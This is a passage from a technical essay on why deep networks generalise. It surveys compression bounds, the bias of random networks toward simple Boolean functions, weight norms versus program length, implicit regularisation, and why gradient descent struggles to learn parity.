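Compression bounds are probably the best candidates for the missing theorem, because they apply to an individual network. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the problem. Lotfi and colleagues make that assumption when they appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets.

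This objection is right, because a bound can't explain why a code fixed in advance contained a short description that fits the data. Given such a description, though, the guarantee requires only one further assumption, that the data are sampled independently. Few hypotheses can have short code words, so the guarantee again depends on the hypothesis belonging to a small set fixed in advance, much as in the classical theory.

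A bolder answer is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we need something like it to explain why induction works at all. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the general claim that the world is simple hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence for it, but this reverses the explanation, since the world's simplicity was supposed to explain the success.

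Past success alone can't justify the assumption either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning which biases work, because one can treat each past problem as a single training example. The theorem also applies to natural selection. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, who survive each day only if they return that day's input unchanged. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has those three answers right. If the original population contained all functions equally, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance. Selection helps only if some functions were more common than others to begin with, as they would be if molecules form simple circuits more often than intricate ones.

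The data may be simple because scientists and engineers decide what to record, how to classify it and what to discard. These choices may leave patterns that a fast search with a preference for simple rules can find, even if nobody puts the patterns in by hand. An image classifier, for instance, receives only the colour values of each pixel. This explanation is plausible for carefully curated collections, but much less so for language models. As Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, these train on whatever text the internet contains, and people hardly constructed that text as a dataset.

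The most modest reply is to give up on a general principle and work out which assumptions hold in each field. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that real photographs have a distinctive statistical structure, and that deep networks are well suited to finding it. The structure includes correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that follow power laws across scales. Researchers can check a claim like this by measuring images. But it is unclear whether Batterman and Woodward would call the structure simple, and their explanation works just as well without the word.

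### Length relative to what a learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that "simplicity" can stand for any preference. In response to Goldblum and colleagues' argument about low-complexity data, they ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" They answer by measuring length relative to the information a learner already has, which they call its vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out and shorter as a compressed file. A computer with internet access needs only a one-line download command, and somebody who has memorised the play needs only the title.

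Formally, they give Solomonoff's predictor access to a store of data, q, which might be a snapshot of the whole internet. A program can then use anything in q at the cost of saying where to find it, including other programming languages. They compare this predictor with a rival whose code is p. On any data x,

$$\text{loss}(\text{Solomonoff with } q) - \text{loss}(\text{rival } p) \;\le\; I_q(p : x) + c$$

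where each loss is the number of bits the predictor needs to encode x, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. The term $I_q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that access to p would save in describing x for somebody who already has q.

If the rival's code contains the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and those answers look random relative to q, the rival may win by about 1,000 bits. An endless string of random numbers unrelated to x would give it no advantage. A second theorem shows that a program of r bits, even one that uses randomness, can't be expected to produce a rival with more than about r bits of new information about x, so a short program can't be expected to produce a predictor that does much better.

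This explains the preference for f₁ in the arithmetic example. A learner can easily settle on f(x) = x after seeing only that f(4) = 4. Nobody can pick out f₂ before seeing all three examples, because that would require already having the equivalent of those examples. The proposal also gives each learner a definite answer about emeralds. English speakers have a store of information in which "green" is the short word, so they should expect green. People whose libraries used "grue" and "bleen" throughout would have the same guarantee for the opposite prediction, until they saw the first new emerald after t.

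Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't guarantee an accurate predictor, only that no other predictor available to the learner will be much better. The guarantee holds when losses are measured in bits but fails when one counts mistakes, because some sequences make the predictor wrong at every step, while either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. If the store of data is finite, one can build it into another universal machine, on which the predictor is Solomonoff's ordinary one. Choosing a vantage point is then equivalent to choosing a language, although the choice is now based on a fact about the learner.

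For a pretrained network, q could include the training data or the weights. For an untrained one, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest q might reflect common computing operations. They cite a proof that networks with random weights favour functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They leave open whether this preference extends to short programs in general and what it means for practical training methods.

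## Whether trained networks follow one measure of complexity

Before training, a network is already more likely to compute some functions than others. Researchers can measure this bias by setting the network's weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a truth table of 128 bits fully describes the function the network computes. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, about 3 × 10³⁸.

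Among ten billion random networks, some functions came up again and again. If every table were equally likely, the networks would almost certainly all have computed different functions. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), a pattern called Zipf's law. The number 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, which makes the probabilities add up to about 1, so the formula had no parameters to fit. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

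Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how well each function's truth table compresses using Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new substrings found while scanning a string and is therefore low for repetitive strings. All the high-probability functions were simple by this measure. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical expression and with two measures of how much its output changes when the input does. These measures agree only roughly, and the paper leaves open which best captures the regularity of real data.

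### Weakening the preference

Such counts don't show that the preference helps a network predict. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the preference. They used networks with ten layers of tanh units, which squash any input into the range from −1 to 1, and varied the standard deviation of the random starting weights, σ, from 1 to 8. Large starting weights make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so random networks compute complicated functions more often.

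For each target function, the researchers trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set. Networks with σ = 8 did much worse than networks with σ = 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target. The σ = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks most often learned a more complex one.

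The σ = 8 networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that a random network of this kind computes each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more often than the average function. But this bias is too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Suppose each function of complexity K has a prior weight proportional to $2^{-aK}$. There are about $2^K$ functions at that level, so their total weight is proportional to $2^{(1-a)K}$. If a is 1, every level has the same total weight. If a is 0.8, any single function at K = 100 has 2⁸⁰ times less weight than one at K = 0, but the whole level has about a million times more.

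In the experiment, the random networks with σ = 1 were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, while those with σ = 8 were overwhelmingly at the complex end. The researchers multiplied the share at each level by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit a training set of a given size. This gave a distribution close to that of the functions gradient descent found with 32, 64 and 100 training rows. For these small networks, random sampling therefore predicts well how complex the functions found by training will be.

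The preprint of the same study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), extends the test to images. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also made more test errors as σ and the number of layers increased. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which made the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks.

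This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the bias changed while the architecture, data and optimiser stayed the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of compressibility. Larger starting weights also make the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, so the σ = 8 networks may have failed because they lost their preference for smooth functions. Mingard and colleagues also say there is nothing fundamental about the Lempel-Ziv measure.

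### Counting the 1s

In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink derives the exact distribution for a different random machine. The machine has layers of k nodes with a single output node on top, and each node computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all k nodes in the layer below.

Adding a random layer at the bottom has a simple effect. For each combination of inputs, the new layer passes up a random pattern of k bits, so the machine's answer is a random draw from the rows of its old truth table. If i of the old table's ℓ = 2ᵏ rows contain a 1, the chance that the new table has exactly j of them is

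$$P(j \mid i) = \binom{\ell}{j}\left(\frac{i}{\ell}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{i}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-j}$$

The proportion of 1s therefore drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. The table gives the probability of individual functions of two inputs. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| Function | No added layers | One added layer | Three added layers |
|---|---|---|---|
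| Always 0, or always 1 | 6.3% | 16.6% | 31.2% |
| A single 1 or a single 0 in the table, such as AND or OR | 6.3% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Two 1s, such as XOR or copying one input | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |

Fink measures a function's simplicity by the number of bits needed to specify how many 1s its truth table has, and then which of the tables with that many 1s it is. As layers are added, the pattern approaches one in which each extra bit roughly halves a function's probability, except for the two constant functions. This halving depends on treating an almost flat distribution as exactly flat. The preference also breaks down at around 2ᵏ layers, when the constant functions dominate.

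The probability of a function in this machine depends only on the number of 1s in its output table, so XOR appears exactly as often as copying an input. With seven inputs, Fink's measure gives about 131 bits for copying the first input, whose table is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and the same for any patternless table with 64 ones. The machine favors functions whose outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s, and only some of those would seem like the simplest explanation.

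Ordinary networks have a related bias towards low-entropy functions, whose outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove that this bias grows with the number of layers in infinitely wide random networks. Some of the compressibility in the sampling experiments therefore probably comes only from this imbalance, since a table with three 1s compresses well wherever they are.

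### The shortest formula

Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, designed a network in which small weights have an exact logical meaning. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes it in full. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit represents a clause such as "x and not y", with a weight of +1 for x and −1 for y, and outputs 1 only when the clause is true. The output unit returns 1 if any clause is true, and a final switch can reverse the answer.

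Every Boolean function can be written as an OR of ANDs, known as disjunctive normal form. For XOR, the formula is "(x and not y) or (y and not x)". It mentions a variable four times, so it has four literals. Each literal needs one non-zero weight, and the squared norm of the first layer equals the number of non-zero weights. So the smallest squared norm with which a network can compute a function equals the number of literals in the function's shortest such formula.

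Weight decay then amounts to a penalty on formula length. Mingard trained networks with seven inputs, using a random sampling method because gradient descent doesn't work directly on weights limited to three values. One target was the parity of four of the inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Its shortest formula has eight clauses and 32 literals. With weight decay, the network learned exactly those eight clauses and made no test errors.

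Networks without weight decay never beat chance on the parity of six or seven inputs, and adding weight decay did not meaningfully help. The formula for seven inputs has 448 literals, the most that any function of seven inputs needs, and accuracy on it fell as the training set grew. Mingard explains this drop using four inputs, where the truth table of parity is 0110100110010110. A learner trained on the first four rows can fit them with the parity of two inputs, which repeats 0110 and gets 4 of the other 12 rows right. If it is trained on the first eight, the shortest formula that fits them is the parity of three inputs, which repeats 01101001 and gets all the remaining rows wrong.

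Parity is also extremely rare among random networks of this kind. With four inputs, its probability is around 2 × 10⁻¹¹, about 700,000 times lower than if all 65,536 functions were equally likely. Yet a short program can compute it by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd.

In 100 million random draws with four inputs, a function's frequency followed its formula length much more closely than its Lempel-Ziv complexity. But formula length didn't fully explain frequency, since parities were rarer than other functions with equally long formulas. The network's design also matters. Ordinary two-layer networks with continuous weights, trained by gradient descent on the same tasks, learned parities of many inputs more easily.

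### From small weights to short programs

Formulas made of ORs of ANDs are a clumsy way to describe functions, so theorists have asked whether small weights correspond to simplicity in richer languages. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates the size of the weights to the size of circuits of logic gates. Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, and real-valued functions, which circuits can only approximate. The theorem covers functions whose circuits may have to grow faster than 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks. For these functions, a weighted sum of the absolute values of the weights gives upper and lower bounds on circuit size that almost match. Minimising this sum finds a circuit that fits the data and whose number of gates is "within a power of 2 of being optimal".

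Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, goes from circuits to programs. His network is a Transformer that applies the same block of weights again and again and gains one position of working memory at each step, so it can simulate any program. Its weights are multiples of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum size. For a computable function f that gives an output for every input, he proves that

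$$N(f) \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

N(f) is the smallest norm of any such network that computes f. Musat calculates the norm by dividing the absolute value of each weight by δ, raising the result to a power p and summing over all the weights. With p = 2, this is the usual squared norm in units of δ². The symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so a network with a norm of N, measured in this way, has at most N non-zero weights. After deleting the units that receive no input, one can describe the network by listing the positions of these weights. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, and everything else adds only a fixed number of bits per weight. The function therefore has a program of about N log₂ N bits, so N can't be much below K/log₂ K.

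The other half turns a program into a network by storing its code in the positions of the non-zero weights. For example, there are 7,624,512 ways to place five non-zero weights in an 8 × 8 matrix, enough to represent any string of 22 bits. That is more than four bits per weight, even though all five have the same value. In larger and sparser matrices, each position encodes more bits, so a program of n bits needs only about n/log₂ n non-zero weights. Musat adds a small circuit that reads the matrix and a fixed network that runs the code. Their size becomes negligible for long programs.

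The theorem justifies treating a small norm as a short program, and Musat uses it to put the norm into an error bound like the one for code lengths. He also proves that if the strength of the weight penalty suits the complexity of the task, the best possible solution compresses the data almost as well as the best single hypothesis under Solomonoff's prior. But the result is asymptotic, and convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, while the matrix sizes in the proof require some 375,000 non-zero weights. Even at a trillion bits, they require about twice as many weights as the formula gives. A better construction could narrow this gap, but at any finite size, one function can have a shorter program than another and still need a larger norm.

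The theorem also concerns only the global optimum, the network with the smallest norm, and Musat doesn't analyse whether training reaches it. The result doesn't carry over to random weights either. He considers ever wider looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero, but if it stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. A prior that shrinks exponentially with the norm also fails, because the number of functions that networks of norm N can compute grows roughly as $2^{N \log_2 N}$, so the prior's sum over all functions is infinite.

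Musat calls these findings partial, but they distinguish two easily confused properties of a function, which are whether a very small network can compute it and whether many networks compute it. A function can have the first property without the second. The theorem is about the first, while the sampling experiments and the learning coefficient are about the second.

### Grokking, and a case where norm penalties fail

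The network that learned addition modulo 113 is an example of grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to predicting well. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Mingard summarises, found that the network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the angle method, and finally removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped when the general method overtook memorisation, so the jump came at the end of a gradual change.

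In grokking, weight decay moves a network from memorising its examples to using a general method. Once the network has memorised the examples, its training error is close to zero and no new data arrive, so the examples hardly change the weights any more. Weight decay still shrinks them, and the general method fits the same examples with smaller weights. Musat cites a proposed theory along these lines, in which training moves through the solutions that fit the data towards those with lower norm. This partly fills the gap left by his theorem, though the clearest cases are small artificial tasks in which the general method happens to need much smaller weights than memorisation does.

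In other experiments, small weights and short descriptions favoured different solutions. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an exact rule, such as some number of As followed by equally many Bs. They penalised the absolute sizes of the weights or their squares, or used no penalty. The networks didn't reach exact solutions, and training moved them away from exact solutions even when they started there. With an MDL objective, exact solutions scored better than approximate ones.

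The networks that started at an exact solution are the most informative, because the optimiser did not have to find one. The usual penalties must have given a worse solution a better score. A squared penalty is 10,000 for a weight of 100 and about 0.14 for a weight of 0.3718, although 100 takes fewer digits to write. An exact rule may need a few large, round weights to make a unit switch cleanly between two states, and a penalty on size discourages such weights.

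Musat's theorem avoids this conflict because it fixes the precision and maximum size of the weights, which limits how many bits each weight can hold. For long enough programs, the norm is then in effect a count of non-zero weights. Abudy and colleagues' result still means that "weight decay favours short programs" isn't a safe description of ordinary training.

### Where the measures part ways

Functions of seven inputs are small enough to compare several measures directly. The last column counts gates with two inputs each.

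| Function | Fink's measure, bits | Literals in shortest formula | Gates in smallest circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy one input | 131 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of all seven inputs | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| Parity of all seven inputs | 131 | 448 | 6 |
| Typical random function | about 130 | about 128 | at least 14 |

The constant function is the simplest under all three measures, and a typical random function is not simple under any of them. The measures differ on other structured functions. Parity is as simple as AND when measured in gates, but it is the most complex function when measured in literals, well above a random one. Under Lempel-Ziv complexity, as with gate count, parity is simpler than a random function.

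Compressibility and formula length also disagree on some repeating patterns. Mingard compares a truth table that repeats 0100 with one that repeats 01001. Both compress about equally well. The first repeats every four rows, so it depends on only two of the inputs, and its formula needs two literals no matter how many inputs there are. The second repeats every five rows, which doesn't match the cycle of any input, so its formula keeps growing as inputs are added.

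Unlike program length, circuit size generally grows with running time. A few lines of code can run for billions of steps, but an ordinary circuit needs gates for every step. A looped network can reuse the same weights across steps. Program length is of little use for ranking functions as small as those in the table, because the choice of programming language can change a function's program length by more than the differences in length between functions.

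All networks might still share one ranking that none of these measures quite captures. Mingard's thesis has the most direct evidence on this. With 100 million random draws each, fully connected networks, convolutional networks, Transformers and graph networks all followed Zipf's law closely, apart from the few most frequent functions. Mingard argues that this is not a coincidence, because a much flatter distribution guarantees errors on new data and a much steeper one makes many functions hard to fit.

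However, when Mingard labelled the same images with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet (a deeper convolutional design with residual connections), the functions that were frequent in one network were ranked differently in the others. Mingard concludes that no universal ranking exists. If a function's complexity is defined as the logarithm of its rank, every network that follows Zipf's law has the same preference for simplicity, but the measure is then different for each architecture. These networks favour some functions over others with the same sharpness, but each architecture has to be studied separately to learn which functions it favours.

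## Simple rules that gradient descent does not find

Random sampling and Musat's theorem both leave out the path training takes from its starting point. If that path makes some solutions more likely than others, no measure of the finished function can fully describe which solutions a network tends to learn.

### Two cases where the norm is enough

In linear regression with more weights than examples, theorists know exactly where the path ends. As Zhang and colleagues showed, weights that start at zero remain a combination of the training inputs. Let w\* be the combination that fits every example, and let w be any other exact fit. Both give the same output on every training input, so w − w\* is perpendicular to all the inputs, and therefore to w\*. By Pythagoras's theorem,

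$$\|w\|^2 = \|w^*\|^2 + \|w - w^*\|^2$$

so w\* has the smallest norm of all exact fits. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 5, the weights (5, 0) differ from (1, 2) by (4, −2), and 25 = 5 + 20.

The result depends on the starting point as well as the update rule. From (4, −2), the same training would end at (5, 0), because gradient descent finds the exact fit nearest to its start. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove that this also holds for a single neuron that passes its weighted sum through a strictly increasing function. They assume that training takes infinitely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, and that it converges to an exact fit.

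Classification has a similar result. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the usual logistic loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so the weights grow forever and only their direction converges. A 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which Vardi and Shamir cite, states that this direction maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The nearest examples determine the direction because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. Maximising the margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1, so the norm describes the outcome here too.

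### Every norm grows while the rank falls

Many researchers hoped that some norm would do the same for deeper networks. Their usual test was matrix completion, in which a learner gets some entries of a matrix and must predict the rest. The learner is a two-layer linear network, which computes the product of two weight matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

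Starting from small weights, gradient descent tends to fill in the matrix so that its rank is low. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that it finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) suggested that no norm would explain this tendency and that theorists would have to analyse the path that gradient descent takes.

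Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the question with a matrix of four entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The learner sees the other three entries and must choose x. The table uses effective rank, a continuous version of rank that approaches 1 as one singular value grows much larger than the rest.

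| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

A small norm requires a small x, whereas a low effective rank requires a large one. Which of them training favours depends on the determinant. Every exact fit has a determinant of x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. During gradient flow, a singular value of the product changes more and more slowly as it approaches zero and never reaches it, so the determinant keeps its starting sign. Under common random starting weights, that sign is positive half the time. When it is positive, the network has to approach a matrix with a determinant of −1 while its own determinant stays above zero. Once the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and its two neighbours are close to 1, x must be above about 100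 to keep the determinant positive. As the training error goes to zero, x grows without limit, and so does every norm.

Razin and Cohen's proof that the error goes to zero covers only two layers and a special starting point, but their experiments with deeper networks and random starts show the same pattern. They suggest that training minimises rank instead. That would still be a form of parsimony, because a d × d matrix of rank r takes only about 2dr numbers to write down. But the suggestion doesn't carry over to all networks. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) has negative results for two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative, and positive results for deep ones.

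### A neuron whose bias no formula describes

Vardi and Shamir proved a more general result about a single ReLU neuron. Suppose it has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three whenever s is zero or negative, and the fit with the smallest norm has s = 0. Starting from zero, gradient flow reaches these values:

| γ | Final s |
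|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

Early in training, the neuron's output on the third input is too high, so the updates lower the third weight. When that output reaches zero, the third example stops contributing to the gradient and the third weight stops changing, so its final value depends on the path training took.

Suppose a function R(w) described the neuron's bias, so that training always found the exact fit with the lowest R. The same exact fits are available for all four values of γ, but training finds a different one for each value. Each of these four fits must have the lowest R, so R must be equal at all four. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole training path, and scaling the targets scales it, so similar equalities hold in every direction and at every size. Together, these equalities link all non-zero weights, so R is constant across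 them and doesn't rank any fit above another.

R could have been any function of the weights, including a code length. Two different non-zero settings of a ReLU neuron never compute the same function, so the theorem also rules out every measure of the finished function, but only as an exact description. With γ = 5, the final norm is less than 0.1% above the minimum. Vardi and Shamir also prove that the final norm is never more than twice the minimum, because gradient flow never moves the weights further from any exact fit. For this neuron, minimizing the norm is a good approximation that misses some effects of the path.

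### A short program with almost no gradient

The path matters far more for parity. A parity rule labels each input of d bits by whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. For d = 30, specifying the subset takes 30 bits, and the rest of the program is a few lines. Slightly more than 30 random examples almost always identify the subset, because each label gives one linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. Elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves them in a fraction of a second.

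Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tried to train networks on this task. Each had a hidden layer of 10d units, enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as d increased, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable training time.

The reason is that the target affects the average gradient only through its correlation with certain functions, which depend on the network alone. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. No function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets, because the squares of those correlations add up to at most the function's own mean square. Here 2ᵈ possible targets share that total. The variance of the gradient across targets, which measures how much the gradient reveals about the secret subset, is therefore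 at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

where G² limits the mean square of the output's sensitivity to the weights. For d = 30, the typical signal is at most G/32,768. Averaging over n random examples leaves a sampling error of roughly G/√n, so the signal would stand out only with about a billion examples. The bound holds for every architecture.

The difficulty disappears if the label is the number of 1s in the secret subset instead of whether that number is odd. The program is about as long and runs about as fast. But each 1 in the subset adds 1 to the label and the other bits have no effect, so a linear model's first gradient already identifies the subset. With parity, no single bit correlates with the label unless the subset has only one member.

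The bound is an average over secret subsets, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable network can learn the parity of all the bits if its designer knows the task. A weak average gradient also doesn't prove that every gradient method fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from gradients on individual inputs, and *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that carefully chosen starting weights could make ordinary gradient descent succeed. According to *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025), the weak signal extends beyond parities to any set of targets that are almost pairwise independent, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned.

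### Low frequencies and learning in stages

Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, much as a sound is a sum of tones. Parities of many bits correspond to high frequencies, because flipping any one of those bits changes the parity. The function's degree is the number of bits in the largest parity it contains.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least about $d^{k-1}$ training steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d. Ignoring constant factors, for d = 30 that is 30 steps for two bits, 900 for three and 20 trillion for ten. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) cites evidence that Transformers also favour functions of low degree and low sensitivity, so flipping one input bit seldom changes the output. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*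 (2026) notes that on continuous inputs, networks often learn low frequencies before high ones.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a linear classifier can account for most of a network's early progress, and that the network learns more complex functions later.

A two-layer linear network shows how such stages can arise. Suppose it learns to reproduce a fully known matrix, starting from small weights aligned with that matrix's singular directions. A singular value s with target m then grows at the rate 2s(m − s). Because the rate depends on s, a small value hardly changes for a while and then rises quickly. Starting from 0.0001, a value with a target of 10 reaches half its target after 0.58 units of time, and one with a target of 1 takes 4.6. Between those times the network's matrix is close to rank 1, although the loss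 does not favor low rank.

Defenders of description length can reply that the stages look like compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) found that as networks get more data, they move from simple to complex features in the same order as an optimal two-part code would. Degree and sensitivity are also properties of the finished function, so either could in principle replace length as the single measure.

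### The same parity by another route

The same parity function can become easy to learn when only the training changes. A parity of 16 bits can be computed as a tree of two-bit parities, with eight pairs at the bottom, then four, two and one. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer Transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if the loss includes these intermediate answers and the training data supply the correct earlier steps. The intermediate answers make the search smaller because the model can look for pairs instead of the whole subset, and 30 bits contain only 435 pairs but about 145 million subsets of 16.

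Kim and Suzuki's model still writes out its intermediate steps when it answers. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer Transformer to answer without them. They started with all the intermediate answers visible, then blanked out the tree one level at a time from the bottom, until only the 30 input bits remained. The loss jumped at each stage and quickly fell back. The final model computed a parity of 16 bits in one pass with 100% accuracy.

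So the network could represent the function all along, but training had no way to reach it. The researchers helped a lot by fixing the attention mask and the connections between layers to match the tree, and by rounding the weights after each update. Without noise, a few dozen final labels already identify the secret subset, so the intermediate answers, though they are extra data, add no new information about the function but put the existing information in a form that gradient descent can use.

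Lintilhac and Shaikh instead explain why intermediate steps help by looking at the solution a model ends up with. They construct a Transformer whose loss rises slowly as its weights move away from the solution, and derive an error bound for parity that grows linearly with the number of bits when the model writes out its steps and exponentially when it doesn't. But the bound assumes that the learner finds a solution at least as flat and as small in norm as theirs. It doesn't account for the training path, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent would find such a solution.

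### Counting computation

Another reply is that description length should include the cost of computation. Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time t to its length, so each doubling of the time costs one bit:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \big(|p| + \log_2 t(p)\big)$$

Levin complexity and Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior both favour programs that are short and fast. Neither explains why gradient descent has trouble finding a hidden parity, because the program for it is also short and fast. The program for a hidden count has almost the same Levin complexity, and an exhaustive search would take about as long to find either program, but gradient descent easily finds only the count.

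*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives an example from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell from coin tosses. The string has low Levin complexity, since the generator is short and fast, but a learner without the seed can do little better than guess.

They therefore apply MDL with a time limit T, choosing only among programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T. The length of the chosen program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures how much structure a learner with that limit can extract. The expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program is the time-bounded entropy. Pseudorandom strings have almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy.

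Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update according to their own state and their neighbours'. There are 256 rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving slowly with longer training. The programs for all three rules have the same length and run for the same number of updates, so Levin's measure hardly distinguishes them. Epiplexity, however, is high only for rule 54.

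In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn a growing collection of patterns and how they interact. With enough computation, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, probably because it learned the short rule itself. A longer program can therefore be the better choice when time is tight, which is still consistent with minimising description length under a limit on computation time.

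Whether such a time limit explains the difficulty of parity depends on noise. If some labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and according to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) the best known algorithm of any kind takes time $2^{O(d/\log d)}$. Computation time then explains the failure without reference to gradient descent. Without noise, elimination is fast, so any realistic time limit would count a hidden parity as easy. A program can also contain the secret subset, and the limit then doesn't include the time spent finding it.

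Finzi and colleagues mention a possible remedy in a footnote, which is to consider only the models that a given optimiser can reach with a given architecture. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly observe that an optimiser may reach only part of the model class. If the measure covered only reachable models, it could rank a hidden parity as hard and a hidden count as easy. But the difference would then come from the list of reachable models, and drawing up that list requires a separate theory of how gradient descent moves. Counting computation extends the preference for short descriptions to learners with limited time, but explaining parity without noise requires a second principle, that the training procedure must also be able to reach the solution.

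## Whether one bias serves every task

Even when training can reach simple solutions, a learner that prefers them will do well only on tasks that have them. Goldblum and colleagues think most real tasks do, so one general-purpose learner could replace many specialised ones. The computer scientist Damien Teney and co-authors tested this idea by changing the learner's bias and found tasks on which a different bias does better.

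### Image networks on tables of data

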